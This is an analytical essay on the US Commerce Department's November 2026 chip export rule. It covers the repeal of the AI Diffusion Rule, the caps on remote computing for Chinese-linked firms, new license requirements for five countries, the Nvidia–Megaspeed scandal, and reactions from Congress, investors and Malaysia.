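Like the Diffusion Rule, the new rule is an interim final rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) refers to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI" because a recent executive order requires that wording. The chips that BIS controls have not changed.

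According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), BIS deleted the country quotas, the caps on validated end users, and the license exceptions for small orders and first-tier buyers. It also removed classification 4E091 for model weights and Red Flag 28, its warning to cloud companies about helping foreign customers train controlled models.

An American developer therefore no longer needs a license under 4E091 to give a Polish bank a copy of a large closed-weight model. This is a smaller step toward sharing than it seems, because Commerce can still restrict models by private letter. With the June order, it stopped all foreign use of two models by sending their developer such a letter, and nothing in the repeal prevents it from sending another. Officials had already found that they could act faster without a published control on weights when they gave it up.

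Morrison Foerster points to two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept: the exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips abroad, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

That reach has no immediate effect on a buyer in Warsaw, because no license is needed. But it would matter as soon as the US restricted Poland. The Commerce Secretary can now add a country to the license requirement after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, and the requirement would cover chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS restricted the whole world and then made exceptions, whereas it now leaves most countries unrestricted but can quickly restrict any of them.

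### Chips rented to Chinese companies

The main new control concerns data centers that rent computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center abroad now needs a license if they know that it will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP. BIS will review applications case by case.

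Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. At full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model. The limit is also less than half of the 1,700 H100s that BIS had been willing to let an ordinary second-tier company buy each year without a license. A limit this low therefore restricts running advanced models as well as training them, and BIS wrote that it was concerned about "training or running" such models.

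Chinese companies can still rent a useful amount of computing power below the limit. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s, so 760 H100s could hold 58 copies of it. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a unified whole, so an operator cannot get around the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Sites that are not linked count separately. They could answer many users' questions but would be poorly suited to training one large model.

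BIS based the control on chip shipments because its past opinions had left rented computing capacity outside the export regulations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reviews those opinions. Sending a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export, and BIS can attach conditions to how the buyer will use the chip. This gives the November rule a firmer legal basis than the June order, in which Commerce treated access to a model as an export.

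The legal basis is less clear for chips already in place. BIS requires a license if a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has received its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers that did so before the rule came out must get a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

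BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a social media app or online shop shows its users. ByteDance, which has plans for data centers in Malaysia, could keep using large numbers of chips there to select videos for TikTok, but would exceed the limit if it used them to train a leading language model. The same chips can do both jobs, so somebody will have to check what ByteDance is running.

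The control also applies only to data centers abroad, so American locations again get easier terms. A Chinese company that rents a large cluster in Virginia does not trigger it, because those chips have never left the country, although other rules may apply. Officials may think they can supervise American data centers better than Malaysian ones.

### Five countries and an American exemption

BIS also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". At the same time, it restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt in the five countries as long as the seller files monthly reports. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the first deadline.

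Suppose an American, a German and a Malaysian company each want 90,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia, and none has Chinese customers. The American company can buy them without a license. The other two need one, and BIS will decide case by case. For both, this is stricter than the preceding 18 months, when BIS did not require licenses for Malaysia.

The German company's position has also worsened relative to the American company's. Under the Diffusion Rule, both could have applied for universal validated status, and both would have faced the same 7 percent limit in Malaysia. BIS has now exempted the American company from any limit but has given the German company no comparable route.

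One security argument for favoring American companies is that US authorities can inspect and prosecute them more easily. The argument would be more convincing if BIS had also exempted at least some allied companies. In January 2025 BIS considered Germany's safeguards good enough for unlimited purchases, and building in Malaysia does not by itself make a German cloud company a smuggling risk.

The choice of countries fits the security reading better. India is not among the five, though it had larger data center plans than Malaysia in early 2025. If officials mainly wanted to prevent large clusters abroad, they would have had more reason to restrict India than Thailand. Four of the five are in Southeast Asia, where smuggling had appeared after earlier controls on other regions, but Brazil is harder to explain this way.

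BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries with a license requirement to get their advanced chips made. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show it. BIS says it wants to oversee companies that use factories in third countries, but a Singaporean company with no connection to China could also find it harder to bring its design to market.

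The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the Commerce Department would also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could double its quota by cooperating, but BIS lists no comparable reward in its summary of the new rule.

### The 2025 and 2026 rules compared

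| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A license for advanced chips to every country, with exceptions | No license for most countries, with restrictions on some destinations and customers |
| Who is restricted | Buyers located or headquartered outside the 19 first-tier places | Buyers in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5; non-American buyers in five more countries; companies with Chinese or other embargoed parents; data centers that serve such companies |
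| By what test | Location, headquarters and security standards | Location, headquarters and the data center's customers |
| What is capped | 49,900 H100s per country over three years; 320,000 per national validated end user by 2027; shares of a universal user's chips | About 760 H100s of unlicensed computing for companies from Macau and embargoed countries |
| American companies abroad | With universal status, at least half of their chips at home and at most 7 percent in one second-tier country | No cap, but monthly reports on chips for the five countries |
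| Companies from close allies | Could apply for universal status, with no minimum share at home | Need a license in the five countries |
| Closed-weight models | License for the weights of the largest models, with an exception for the first tier | No classification for model weights |
| What is free | First-tier purchases, small orders almost everywhere, open weights and online use of models | Unlimited chips for most countries, if the data center has no large customers from Macau or an embargoed country |

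For Poland, Portugal and India, the new rule is much looser than the text of the Diffusion Rule. But no company ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's quotas, and the license requirements in force on 19 November were stricter than those in force the day before.

### Authorship and the scandal at Nvidia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

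The Treasury does not normally review export licenses with BIS, so its role suggests that people outside the usual process wanted a stricter policy than BIS had been pursuing. The head of BIS had reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, so one part of the government may have been loosening controls on China while another tightened them, as Graham Allison's bargaining explanation would predict. The rule's authorship makes it weaker evidence of what BIS wanted and stronger evidence of what the White House wanted, because the National Security Council works directly for the president.

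BIS released the rule on Monday, 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that he left amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese executive who used to lead the Singapore company Megaspeed. Stan notes that he had acknowledged an affair with her. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company also rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia.

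Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $25,000 per chip, the price used for the H200 and H100 estimates above, $12 billion would buy 480,000 chips, nearly ten times Singapore's old quota.

The new controls match the Megaspeed case closely. They cover Chinese customers who rent chips, and non-American companies that import them into Singapore and Malaysia. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

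But officials are unlikely to have started work on the rule that week. It is 132 pages long and amends ten parts of the export regulations, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited". The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The scandal more plausibly affected the rule's timing and strictness. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had expected some of the provisions but not others, and that Washington also expected Congress to scrutinize chip smuggling.

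### Reactions in Congress, business and Malaysia

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule the day it was released. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but by May BIS had approved more than 879,000 somewhat older or weaker ones for Chinese companies.

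Gayed, who writes for investors, praised the same rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. He also thought it favored American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets. He was presenting Nvidia's shares as an investment idea, so he had a reason to stress the good news. His view does not contradict Moolenaar's, because Gayed was writing mainly about the repeal and Moolenaar about the controls on China.

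Investors in Malaysia expected the new rule to cost them money. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the stocks fell sharply on 17 November, with MN Holdings down as much as 19 percent during the day. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

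Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply with the rule and asked Washington for clarification. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), his ministry would notify 117 approved projects once it received the official requirements.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more critical on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He objected to the headquarters test, which lets Washington decide who can fund a data center in Malaysia. His objection resembles the European complaint of January 2025 that Washington was dividing the EU's single market.

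Johari also asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him telling parliament that his officials lacked proper records of them. License applications and monthly reports will give BIS much of this information. Washington has threatened to punish governments that tolerate evasion, so if it refused to share the names with Malaysia, that would suggest it is more interested in leverage than in enforcement.

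### How the new rule fits the four readings

The security reading explains the replacement better than it explained the Diffusion Rule. BIS no longer limits the size of data centers in friendly countries, and its restrictions now target rented chips and suspected smuggling routes. A non-American company in Malaysia can in principle get a license for any number of chips. The hardest facts for this reading to explain are the treatment of allied companies there and the approval of H200s for China itself.

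Most of the evidence for the concentration reading has disappeared from the regulations. BIS has stopped keeping foreign clusters a generation behind, requiring American companies to keep half of their chips at home, and reserving the best closed-weight models for the first tier. An Indian company may build as large a cluster as it can afford. But officials may still want what Jake Sullivan wanted and think the market will provide it. Most of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States with no quotas in force.

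The American exemption supports the commerce reading, since it gives American cloud companies an advantage over every rival in five growing markets. The rest of the rule fits that reading less well, because American companies also need licenses to supply large Chinese customers from data centers abroad, and Nvidia will lose sales if its buyers lose those customers.

The threat of import restrictions suggests that Washington is bargaining, because it could use access to the whole American market to change how a country polices chips. So far, the known demands concern smuggling and remote access. If Washington starts removing countries from the list in return for investment, much as it rewarded the UAE, the case that it is bargaining more broadly will be much stronger.

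The timing makes all of these inferences less certain. Officials released the rule four days after the industry's most prominent executive resigned, when appearing lax about Chinese access would have been unusually damaging. In a quieter month they might have chosen fewer countries or a higher limit, and they could still change both after the comment period. "Case-by-case" review could also turn out to be strict or lenient in practice. The decisions on existing data centers, due around 17 February 2027, will be the first sign of how much computing power the administration will let Chinese companies rent.
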